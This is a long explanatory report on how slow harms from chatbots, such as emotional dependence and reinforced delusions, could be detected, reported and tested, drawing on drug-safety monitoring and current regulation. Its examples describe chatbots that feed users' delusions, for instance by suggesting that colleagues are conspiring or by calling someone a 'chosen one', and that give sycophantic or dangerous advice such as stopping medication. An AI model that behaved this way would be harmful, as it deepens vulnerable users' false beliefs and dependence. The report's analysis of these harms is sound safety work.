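Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag the wrong people if the condition is rare. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it correctly leaves alone. The share of alarms that are correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

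where prevalence is the share of users who have the condition.

Suppose 0.15% of users are emotionally dependent, and a classifier detects dependence with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who are dependent and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of the flagged users would be dependent.

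The table shows how much depends on specificity when sensitivity stays at 90%.

| Specificity | Correct alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

False alarms can also inflate estimates of how common a problem is. In the worked example, the classifier flags 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but its October announcement doesn't give its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity. If its 0.15% figure were the uncorrected share of users flagged by a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.06%.

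Checking users every week increases the number of unaffected users who get a false alarm. With a specificity of 99% and independent errors each week, about 41% of them would get at least one in a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because some people, such as a novelist whose main character is suicidal, would set off the alarm repeatedly.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose flagged users get a short questionnaire that also has a sensitivity of 90% but a specificity of 95%. If its errors were unrelated to the classifier's, 1,215 dependent users and about 500 others would still be flagged, so 71% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 dependent users, compared with 150 for the classifier alone, and would miss more if some users ignored the questionnaire.

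Therapists can tolerate a system in which four out of five warnings are false because they were going to see the client anyway and can spend a few minutes asking how things are. A chatbot company with 800 million users would get about nine million alarms a week from a system with 99% specificity. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, the company would need nearly 38,000 full-time reviewers.

### Privacy and consent

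Detecting a change over time requires a record of the past. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that writes short "safety summaries" of conversations that raised serious concerns. ChatGPT can use these summaries in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. They don't yet cover emotional reliance or delusions, two of the problems most likely to develop slowly.

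OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Those limits are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how long it keeps the summaries or whether users can read and correct them. Correction matters because the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations. If a summary wrongly recorded that the novelist was suicidal, ChatGPT might treat later questions about the plot as signs of danger.

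Therapy clients know what their questionnaires are for, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and sometimes mentions a divorce hasn't agreed to weekly mental health checks. Many young people who confide in chatbots have told nobody else, and some might stop confiding if they knew that software was estimating their risk of mental illness. They might then lose that support or move to an app with no safeguards.

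Asking for permission avoids some of these problems, but many users may refuse, including those with the most to hide. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts, 167 of the 303 people agreed to donate their chats. It would therefore be reasonable to treat emergencies differently from gradual change. A chatbot has to respond to an explicit suicide plan in the current conversation whether or not the user agreed to monitoring. Tracking someone's sleep and friendships for months is more intrusive and less urgent, so it should be optional.

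A company could ask for that permission when the user is calm, and let the user see the record, delete it and choose who else, if anyone, gets a warning. It could also store less data, such as a weekly count of reassurance requests, which reveals much less than the conversations do. Nguyen and colleagues ran their classifiers on their own machines so that the transcripts never went to an outside company. As phones become more powerful, some monitoring could happen on the user's device.

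The company must also keep the results away from its sales staff. A list of users who would be distressed to lose their chatbot can help protect them, but sales staff could also use it to decide whom to charge more.

### What should happen after a warning?

Most alarms are likely to be false, so the first response should do little harm if nothing is wrong. Suppose the student whose friends went quiet has agreed to monitoring. Over six weeks she has started chatting later at night, turned down three invitations and twice said she wanted to cut back. The chatbot might say, "You've mentioned missing a few evenings out, and that you'd like to spend less time here. How do you feel about that now?"

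If she replies that she has exams until Friday, the chatbot can drop the subject. If she says she no longer knows what to say to people, it can help her write to a friend and suggest a counsellor if the problem continues. It shouldn't tell her she is addicted, because neither the log nor a questionnaire can establish that. It also shouldn't suddenly lock her out, since she may have nobody else to talk to at the moment.

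Signs of immediate danger call for a faster and firmer response. OpenAI's measures include refusing to give harmful details, providing crisis resources and helping connect people with someone they trust. These measures must also work in long conversations, because the people most at risk of dependence may talk for hours. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one area where its safeguards can fall short. By October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

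Involving another person, such as a parent or a clinician, could help more than an on-screen message, but a mistake would also do more damage. A false alarm might reveal a teenager's private conversations to a parent who is the cause of the distress. An adult user could name a trusted contact in advance, as many people do for medical emergencies. Except in an emergency, the chatbot should still ask the user before contacting that person.

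These methods have less evidence behind them than monitoring in therapy, which has modest benefits. To test them, a company could recruit volunteers, randomly assign half to receive such check-ins about dependence, and compare the groups' sleep, friendships and success at cutting down three months later. Both groups would still need the usual response to emergencies. The company should include people who stop using the chatbot in the comparison, since some will have recovered and others will have switched to a competitor's chatbot and kept the same habit.

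## Who records harm from therapies, drugs and chatbots now?

Drug companies must report serious suspected side effects to the regulator, usually within 15 days of learning of them. This is the best-developed system for recording harm, but it doesn't cover psychotherapy, which has no equivalent, or the chatbots most people use. A company that found its chatbot was making users dependent would rarely have to report it to anyone.

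### How drug safety reporting works

Trials can easily miss a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, there is only about a 26% chance that at least one case will occur among 3,000 people given it in a trial. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after a drug reaches the market, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Britain set up its system, the Yellow Card scheme, in 1964, after the morning sickness drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs the scheme.

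The Yellow Card scheme originally relied on health professionals to report side effects. MHRA's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* recommended opening it to patients, who may notice effects that would otherwise go unreported. Patients can now report a side effect in themselves, their child or someone they care for, and a suspicion is enough, according to YCC Scotland's *Patient Yellow Card 2018* (2020).

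The patient charity FMA UK lists four essential parts of a Yellow Card report: the side effect, the suspected medicine, information about the person affected and the reporter's contact details. MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* also suggests giving the dose, the dates, and how serious the reaction was and how it ended. For example, a report might record that a 54-year-old woman started a blood pressure tablet on 3 March, had a dry cough by 13 March and recovered within a week of stopping. The timing suggests that the tablet caused the cough but doesn't prove it.

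Regulators look for signals, which are patterns in the reports that suggest a possible new harm. According to the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*, they compare the reports with published research and the side effects of other drugs for the same condition. They can then restrict who takes the drug, change the dose or add a warning.

People who report harm get no treatment or compensation for doing so. In *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a study for the MHRA, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) compare reporting to giving blood, because it mainly protects other people.

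### Why reports are hard to interpret

Most drug side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported with the number that had probably occurred. In a typical study, 94% went unreported.

A reporting scheme also doesn't count how many people took the drug. Suppose regulators receive 200 reports of insomnia for a drug that 4 million people take, and 50 for a drug that 200,000 people take. The second drug has fewer reports, but its reporting rate is five times higher. Regulators can often estimate the number of users from prescription or sales figures, which come from outside the scheme.

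Publicity can change the number of reports without any change in the amount of harm. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients but not the active ingredient. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, during heavy media coverage (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009, *Thyroxine*). A wave of reports about chatbots after a widely covered suicide would be similarly hard to interpret.

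Reports work best for unusual events that soon follow a new drug. They work less well for common problems, because patients and doctors have little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Most doctors wouldn't suspect a painkiller when an older person has a heart attack. Loneliness and low mood are even more common, so it would be hard to use reports to link them to a chatbot someone had been using for a year.

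### How seldom therapy trials record harm

*Mostly harmless?* (Allison, Looi and colleagues, 2024) points out that regulators require drug trials to report adverse effects, but nobody requires this of psychotherapy trials. Klatte and colleagues cite a review of trials for persistent depression in which 39 of 42 drug studies, but only one of nine psychotherapy studies, gave information on adverse events.

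Jonsson and colleagues (2014) examined 132 trials of psychological treatments. Only 28 showed any sign that researchers had monitored patients for harm, and only four described both the adverse events and how researchers had collected the data. Trials of digital treatments are little better. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review in which 26% of trials reported adverse events in their main paper.

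One reason is that most journals don't require it, according to Rozental and colleagues. They also found that some researchers expected therapists to resist monitoring. A clinic could use the results to compare or blame individual therapists, who might respond by sending their most severely ill patients elsewhere.

Allison and colleagues argue that clinical guidelines should recommend psychotherapy more cautiously until there is better evidence on harm. That may go too far for depression, since people in control groups deteriorate more often than people in therapy. But Allison and colleagues are right that patients can't give fully informed consent when nobody can tell them how common the other harms are.

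Surveys provide some of the missing data. Allison and colleagues describe the survey in which 5.2% of patients reported lasting bad effects, and a later one in which 14% of NHS patients treated for anxiety or depression did. The second survey covered specialist services, whose patients tend to be more seriously ill. Patients were more likely to report lasting harm if they hadn't had the right number of sessions or hadn't discussed their progress with the therapist.

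Outside research, patients can complain to a therapist's employer or professional body. Complaints procedures deal mainly with misconduct, so they are little use to someone who got worse despite competent treatment. England's NHS talking therapy services collect symptom scores at almost every session, which show how many patients deteriorate but not why.

### Asking the patient or the therapist

The Negative Effects Questionnaire, which Rozental and other researchers published in 2016, is one tool that could make the recording of harm more consistent. Its original version has 32 items on problems such as new symptoms, poor treatment, stigma, hopelessness and dependence. For each, patients say whether it happened, how badly it affected them, and whether they blame the treatment or something else.

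Someone could adapt the questionnaire for chatbots by changing a few words. But patients can be wrong about what caused a problem, and a person who enjoys depending on a chatbot may not consider that dependence a negative effect. Rozental and colleagues warn that people questioned only after treatment may misremember what happened, while an early answer can't show whether a bad effect lasted.

Therapists fill in the psychiatrist Michael Linden's checklist, which is the basis of the procedure described at the start for separating unwanted events, side effects and malpractice. They rate how likely it is that treatment caused each event, from "unrelated" to "definitely related", and how severe the event was.

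Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues used the checklist to interview 100 therapists, each about one patient. When first asked, about three-quarters of the therapists weren't aware of any unwanted effects. The checklist interviews identified at least one unwanted event for 98 patients and side effects for 43. Many were minor or brief, but the difference shows how much an open question can miss. With a chatbot, there is no therapist who knows the patient, so the closest equivalent would be an independent clinician who reads the logs and interviews the user.

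### Would anyone record a slow harm from a chatbot?

Suppose the student whose friends went quiet has talked to a general-purpose assistant every night for a year. She has tried and failed to cut down, and she has stopped seeing people. No single conversation was alarming. The table shows how likely the main systems at the end of 2026 are to record what happened to her.

| System | What it collects | Covers general-purpose assistants? | Would it catch her dependence? |
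|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Generally not | No |
| Britain's Yellow Card scheme | Suspected harm from regulated devices | Mostly not | Very unlikely |
| California's companion chatbot law | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Probably some | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Yes, if built on the most powerful models | Only if she became seriously ill and the company found out |
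| US Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Documents and data from chosen companies | Yes | Only as part of a company's statistics |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly from news reports | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Companies' own disclosures | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Yes | Possibly, as part of an estimate |

### Medical device rules in the United States

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The maker must then tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Patients and clinicians can also report problems.

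A product's intended use depends largely on what its company claims about it. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but an ordinary chatbot generally isn't, even if millions of people use it when they are depressed. In its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, the research institute Data & Society objects that people regularly use chatbots as mental health tools. Most commercial mental health apps also avoid FDA review because companies sell them as wellness products.

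In November 2026, GAO reported (GAO-27-109184) that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. The device system therefore has no authorised mental health chatbot to monitor. Two companies have advertised that the FDA gave their products a designation that speeds up review, but the designation doesn't guarantee approval.

The FDA had asked its advisers about such products a year earlier. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair opened the 6 November meeting by excluding broadly available AI tools. The committee considered hypothetical devices, starting with a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression who weren't in therapy. The committee wanted the maker to track overuse and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events. It also wanted monitoring that could detect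 deterioration. Those measures might well catch the student's dependence, but only if a doctor had prescribed her the chatbot.

Several speakers questioned the boundary between wellness products and devices. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said the categories overlap and vulnerable users may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change so often. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company behind the wellness app Ash, replied in effect that existing rules deal with the main risks of such products. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose relationships with AI tools had undermined their plans to see more people. A clinician's anecdote at a public meeting can't replace a reporting system, which would need to count slow harms of this kind.

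According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, the FDA had not published guidance on the subject or held a second meeting by late September 2026.

### Britain's Yellow Card scheme

Britain has gone further than the United States in adapting its reporting scheme to digital mental health tools. Since 16 June 2025, device makers have had stricter duties to report incidents to the MHRA. The agency's examples of serious incidents now include a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. It has also edited the Yellow Card website to make clear that people can report problems with such tools.

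The scheme still covers only regulated devices. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that device rules may not apply to some of these chatbots. The rules would not normally cover an assistant with no stated medical purpose.

Few people may report a harm that develops slowly, even if the chatbot is regulated. Humphreys and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 200 people, including patients, teenagers and professionals, and suggest that a person must understand that a product can do harm, recognise that it has, know where to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to do so.

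The student might not recognise the harm, know where to report it or choose to report it. Many participants thought mental health apps posed no risk, since they could just stop using one that didn't work. Those who worried about addiction and isolation said users would find these hard to recognise in themselves. Few had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and nobody, including the health professionals, thought of it unprompted as a place to report problems with a digital tool. Most users said they wouldn't report suspected harm because they didn't know how, doubted it would make a difference or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. They were more likely to speak up if a professional had recommended the app, because they could tell that person directly. Most people choose a general-purpose assistant for themselves, so they may have no such person to tell.

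The sample wasn't designed to produce percentages, and people may act differently when something actually goes wrong. But a national commission on AI in healthcare heard similar concerns about under-reporting and low awareness. In September 2026, it recommended improving the scheme and having makers of AI devices report on performance more regularly, according to the trade news site HTN. For its *Patient safety essay competition* (2026), the MHRA asked medical and pharmacy students to explain how the scheme could detect more AI-related adverse events.

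### State laws on companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law could cover a general-purpose assistant, though a company might dispute that.

The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made.

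That number, like OpenAI's weekly estimates, could rise for reasons unrelated to harm. It also won't include the student, who has never mentioned suicide. The break reminders might help some teenagers, but nobody is required to record whether they do.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a response to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, but it doesn't require companies to report how often users are harmed. Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy, but the ban creates no record of what happens to people who confide in an ordinary assistant.

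More laws may follow. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, warns that a patchwork of rules would make compliance harder without giving children much protection. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to shape these rules to exempt some of their main products. Such exemptions matter a lot for slow harm, because people often confide in the same assistants they use for homework and recipes.

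### Serious incidents in the European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission's AI Office. Under a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a company must make a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health.

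Unlike the device rules, this duty doesn't depend on a product's medical purpose, so it could apply if an assistant encouraged a man's delusions until he needed hospital treatment. But the company would have to learn of the case and have reason to think its model was involved. The student's isolation would probably not be serious enough to count as an incident. Even 100,000 similar cases might not count, because the definition covers serious harm rather than small harms to many people.

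The Act also has rules for high-risk AI systems, which can include software in medical devices. An ordinary assistant doesn't become high-risk just because people confide in it. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In practice, this also delays incident reporting for high-risk systems.

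### Inquiries, news reports and company figures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand information that companies would otherwise keep private. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

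If a company has tracked dependence among its users, the FTC could find out. But an inquiry covers a limited period, and the FTC can't learn from it what a company never measured. The results may also take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to provide data, and it published its report in September 2024.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that began in 2020, accepts reports from anyone about any kind of AI. Editors review each report and group those about the same event. Most reports come from the news, so the archive includes deaths that followed conversations with chatbots but is unlikely to include a student who has stopped going out. As with drug reports, publicity affects what gets reported, and the number of users is missing. News articles also usually contain less clinical detail than Yellow Card reports.

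Companies' figures come closest to capturing slow harm, because companies can see how all their users behave. OpenAI's estimate of how many users were unusually attached to ChatGPT could have included someone like the student, but it wouldn't show whether she was getting worse. Anthropic's figures on sycophancy don't cover how users fared afterwards. Both companies chose what to measure and when to publish it, and neither has to do so again.

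## What would adverse-event monitoring for chatbots require?

A system that could record the student's dependence would need more than a complaints form. Someone would have to define the harm, gather reports of it, count how many people used each version of the chatbot, judge whether the chatbot caused the harm, and have the power to act.

Several published proposals borrow from drug and aviation safety. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), Frances and Ramos call for continuous monitoring and public reporting of all adverse effects, as with medicines. Dohnány and colleagues want companies to monitor risks after release, whether or not a model is meant for clinical use. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues say a reporting system for AI must specify which events to report, what to say about them, who reports, how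 quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties and protections apply.

These proposals contain little detail on psychological harm that develops slowly, so the severity grades, action thresholds and randomised trial below are illustrations, not published standards.

### Which events should count?

Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of severe events, because broad criteria can flood an agency with trivial reports. They would make reporting compulsory for those events and voluntary for milder ones. The risk is that only sudden harms will be counted as severe. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) argues that monitoring concentrates on acute harms such as suicide partly because these are visible and expose companies to lawsuits. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that people can also deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from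 others, even if a chatbot never writes anything plainly unsafe.

One solution is to grade slow harms by how much damage they have done. Clinicians already describe addiction in stages, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used those stages to build their simulated users. Excessive use comes first, followed by failed attempts to stop, decline at work or home, and chronic dependence. The table applies a similar progression to two harms from chatbots.

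| Grade | Emotional dependence | Strengthening of a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mild | Has failed to cut down and sees friends less | Is surer of the belief but will consider other explanations |
| 2. Moderate | Often loses sleep or misses work because of chatting | Acts on the belief, for instance by avoiding a colleague |
| 3. Severe | Has lost a job, left a course or stopped seeing people | Needs urgent psychiatric care or stops essential medication |
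| 4. Life-threatening or fatal | Attempts suicide or dies after losing access | Endangers or loses a life because of the belief |

The student would be at grade 3. The definition could require that dependence has lasted at least a month, to avoid counting a bad week. The grade doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the problem.

Near misses are also worth recording, such as when a chatbot advises someone to stop taking lithium and the person ignores the advice. A system that recorded only major harm would miss most of the incidents it could learn from. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

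Wei and Heim also show why the wording of a reporting rule matters. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Companies could similarly avoid a rule that covered only "companion" chatbots by calling their products productivity tools.

### Where would the reports come from?

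A report button inside the chatbot would probably collect far more reports than a government website, because people mostly complain to whoever supplied the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency.

But a man who thinks a chatbot has revealed his secret mission won't press the button to report it, though his wife might. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports that users, relatives, partners and friends sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, over about six months. Many described delusional beliefs, heavy use and serious damage to work or relationships. The reports can't show how common such harm is, but they show that families will supply details if asked. The form should let them describe a gradual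 change. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has spent two weeks telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one".

Clinicians can add a diagnosis and a medical history if they know the patient uses a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend routinely asking about chatbot use when someone develops psychosis, unstable moods or behavioural problems, including whether the use clusters around sleeplessness, intoxication or stress.

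*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that complaints are unlikely to be enough, even with all these reporters, and calls for active monitoring as well. Classifiers could search chat logs for signs of harm in people who never complain. A company could also survey a random sample of users every few months, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. Only the survey could estimate how common a slow harm is, because every other source depends on somebody noticing the harm or the user mentioning it in a chat.

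Several reports may describe the same case. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found that 71 news articles described only 36 cases. A monitoring system therefore has to link reports about the same person before counting cases.

### How many people used each version?

An increase in adverse-event reports may just mean that more people are using chatbots. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately. It tries this for conversations in which Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage either.

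| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The estimates suggest that total harm grew by about two-thirds while the average conversation became safer. Someone looking only at the database entries could conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", but after allowing for uncertainty they give that label a probability of only 58.6%.

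The totals are probably too high because failure rates that OpenAI had measured on challenging conversations were applied to every conversation about suicide, on every company's chatbot. A developer could replace most of this guesswork with its own records of how many people used each version, and for how long.

An overall count can hide a problem in one group. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug monitoring to AI, recommends separate baselines by age. Longer sessions may indicate healthy interest in adults but dependence in teenagers.

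Slow harm is also hard to attribute to a single version of a chatbot, because a person who becomes dependent over a year may have used five. The record should list them all. Attributing the harm only to the version in use when the report arrived would make the newest model look responsible for the effects of earlier ones.

### Finding a signal in the reports

Drug regulators often look for signals of harm without knowing how many people took a drug. One method is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a product's reports that concern a particular problem with the same share for other products. The table uses invented figures to compare a new version of a chatbot with earlier ones.

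| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Earlier versions | 120 | 5,880 | 6,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (120 ÷ 6,000) = 6% ÷ 2% = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of the new version's reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 4.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is more than 50. A common rule in drug safety is to look further when this statistic is at least 4, the ratio between the shares is at least 2, and there are at least three reports.

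The ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the new version triples anyone's risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that such measures can raise hypotheses but can't estimate risk or establish a cause. Suppose people used the new version for 100 million user-months (a user-month is one person using it for one month) and the earlier versions for 300 million. The new version then has 0.6 reports of delusions per million user-months, 50% more than the 0.4 for the earlier versions. The ratio is higher than this because people made fewer complaints of other kinds per user-month about the new version.

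The ratio can also hide a real problem. If users sent another 2,000 complaints about the new version's cold tone, its total would reach 3,000 and the share concerning delusions would fall to 2%. The ratio would drop to 1, even though just as many people had reported delusions. A developer that knows its user numbers should therefore calculate both the ratio and the rate.

Running both versions with simulated users can test a signal of this kind within days. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* that concerning behaviour built up over simulated conversations and that intervening early in an escalation reduced it. If the new version went along with simulated delusions more often than the old one, the signal would be much more credible.

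### Did the chatbot cause it?

In an invented case, an accountant's relationship ends in February and he begins to sleep badly. In March he starts talking to a chatbot for hours each night. He mentions that two colleagues keep glancing at each other, and the chatbot suggests they may be coordinating against him. By late April he thinks their emails contain coded threats, and he stops going to work. His sister persuades him to delete the app on 2 May. He starts antipsychotic medication on 6 May, and by the end of the month he doubts that there were any threats. In July he stops the medication and reinstalls the app, and the belief returns within two weeks.

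Drug-safety assessors would ask whether the problem began after the exposure, faded when the exposure stopped and returned when it resumed, and whether anything else could explain the problem.

| Question | Evidence against the chatbot | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the belief follow the chats? | It hardened after weeks of nightly use | He was already sleeping badly and suspicious |
| Did it fade when he stopped? | Yes, within a month | He began medication four days later |
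| Did it return when he resumed? | Yes, within two weeks | He had just stopped the medication |
| What did the chatbot write? | It proposed that his colleagues were acting together | He had raised the glances himself |

The WHO-UMC system, a standard method for judging single cases, would probably rate the chatbot's role as "possible". The timing fits, but an illness that was developing anyway could also explain the case. A rating of "probable" would require other causes to be unlikely, which they might have been if he had recovered before taking any medication. Most drug cases also fall between "certain" and "unlikely", and no such system gives a reliable numerical probability.

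One judgment can change how strongly a drug is linked to an adverse event. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes a patient whose psychosis scored 4 on the Naranjo scale, a ten-question checklist, making the tuberculosis drug a "possible" cause. If the doctors had ruled out his other medicines as causes, the score would have been 7, or "probable".

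Chat logs give assessors a record of what the suspected cause did, which drug cases lack. Bergson and colleagues sorted chatbots' roles in psychosis into four types. A catalyst brings on symptoms in someone previously healthy, an amplifier worsens existing ones, a coauthor helps develop a harmful story, and an object is what the delusion is about. The accountant's log is evidence that the chatbot was a coauthor and perhaps an amplifier, but it can't show that the chatbot was a catalyst, because nobody knows whether he was already becoming ill.

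Asking him to resume the chats as a test would be unethical, but people often resume on their own, so an assessor should stay in touch for several months. Published cases seldom include this follow-up. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, found that most cases also lacked a structured psychiatric assessment, and that none established that a chatbot caused the delusion.

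The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that a signal typically needs more than one report. It assesses a series of cases using the Bradford Hill criteria, which include whether the findings are consistent and whether greater exposure brings greater risk. The exposure criterion is a weak test for chatbots, because people who are becoming ill may use them more.

### When to investigate, roll back or warn the public

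*The Watchtower Imperative* proposes escalating incidents by severity rather than number, so that one very serious case can trigger action when many minor ones would not. Dai and colleagues suggest that widespread reports of dangerous sycophancy could lead a company to restore an earlier model. Neither gives numerical thresholds, but a company might begin with triggers like these.

| Action | Possible trigger |
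|---|---|
| Investigate | A proportional reporting ratio of 2 or more with at least three reports, or a single death in which the log shows dangerous encouragement |
| Roll back | A higher rate of severe harm per user, supported by simulated conversations or a randomised comparison |
| Tell the public | Any rollback for safety, or a credible risk that users could reduce themselves |

Rolling back a chatbot update should require less proof of harm than withdrawing a medicine, because the previous version is usually still available and works for most purposes. But the older version may have faults of its own, and some users will have grown attached to the new one. A rollback also won't help if every recent version causes the same slow harm.

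As with individual users, weekly checks would produce false alarms. If each week's fresh data carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Gailmard and colleagues cite the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American monitoring system whose statisticians use sequential methods. These methods require stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall risk of a false alarm low.

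Wei and Heim suggest that companies could file a short report soon after discovering a severe event and add the results of an investigation later. Companies could issue public notices the same way. They should give the number of users alongside the number of cases, and state if the cause is still unknown.

### Testing a new version on a random share of users

A chatbot company can give a new version to randomly selected users and leave everyone else on the current one. If the first group then fares worse, the new version is the likely reason. A drugmaker can't choose who takes a drug once it is on sale, so the people who take it may differ from those who don't. OpenAI's small-scale test of its April 2025 update mainly showed whether users liked the new version.

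The company could invite adults to a three-month safety trial and assign those who agree to the new or the current version. Participants would complete the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire at the start and end. The main outcome would be the share whose score rose by at least six points, the threshold for reliable change calculated earlier. The company would also ask about failed attempts to cut down on use, time spent with other people, and any benefits.

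The smaller the rise in deterioration the trial must detect, the more people it needs. The table assumes that 10% of people would deteriorate on the current version and that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| Deterioration with the new version | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3,800 |
| 11% | 14,700 |
| 10.5% | 57,800 |

If half of the participants did not answer the final questionnaire, a trial designed to detect a rise to 11% would need to recruit about 59,000 people. That is very large for a psychotherapy trial, but it is fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company would also have to follow up with the people who dropped out, since they might be the ones who got worse.

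Using a classifier to compare the two groups' chats would be cheaper, but it could give the wrong answer. People might stop confiding in a colder model, so their chats would mention fewer troubles. The classifier would then record an improvement even if they felt worse.

Three months is also too short to detect some harms, but developers replace models quickly, which makes it hard to test one version for longer. A longer trial could instead randomise a behaviour. For example, half the participants could use a chatbot that mentions other sources of support more often, and the company could keep that difference through several updates. The trial still couldn't show whether both groups would have been better off without a chatbot.

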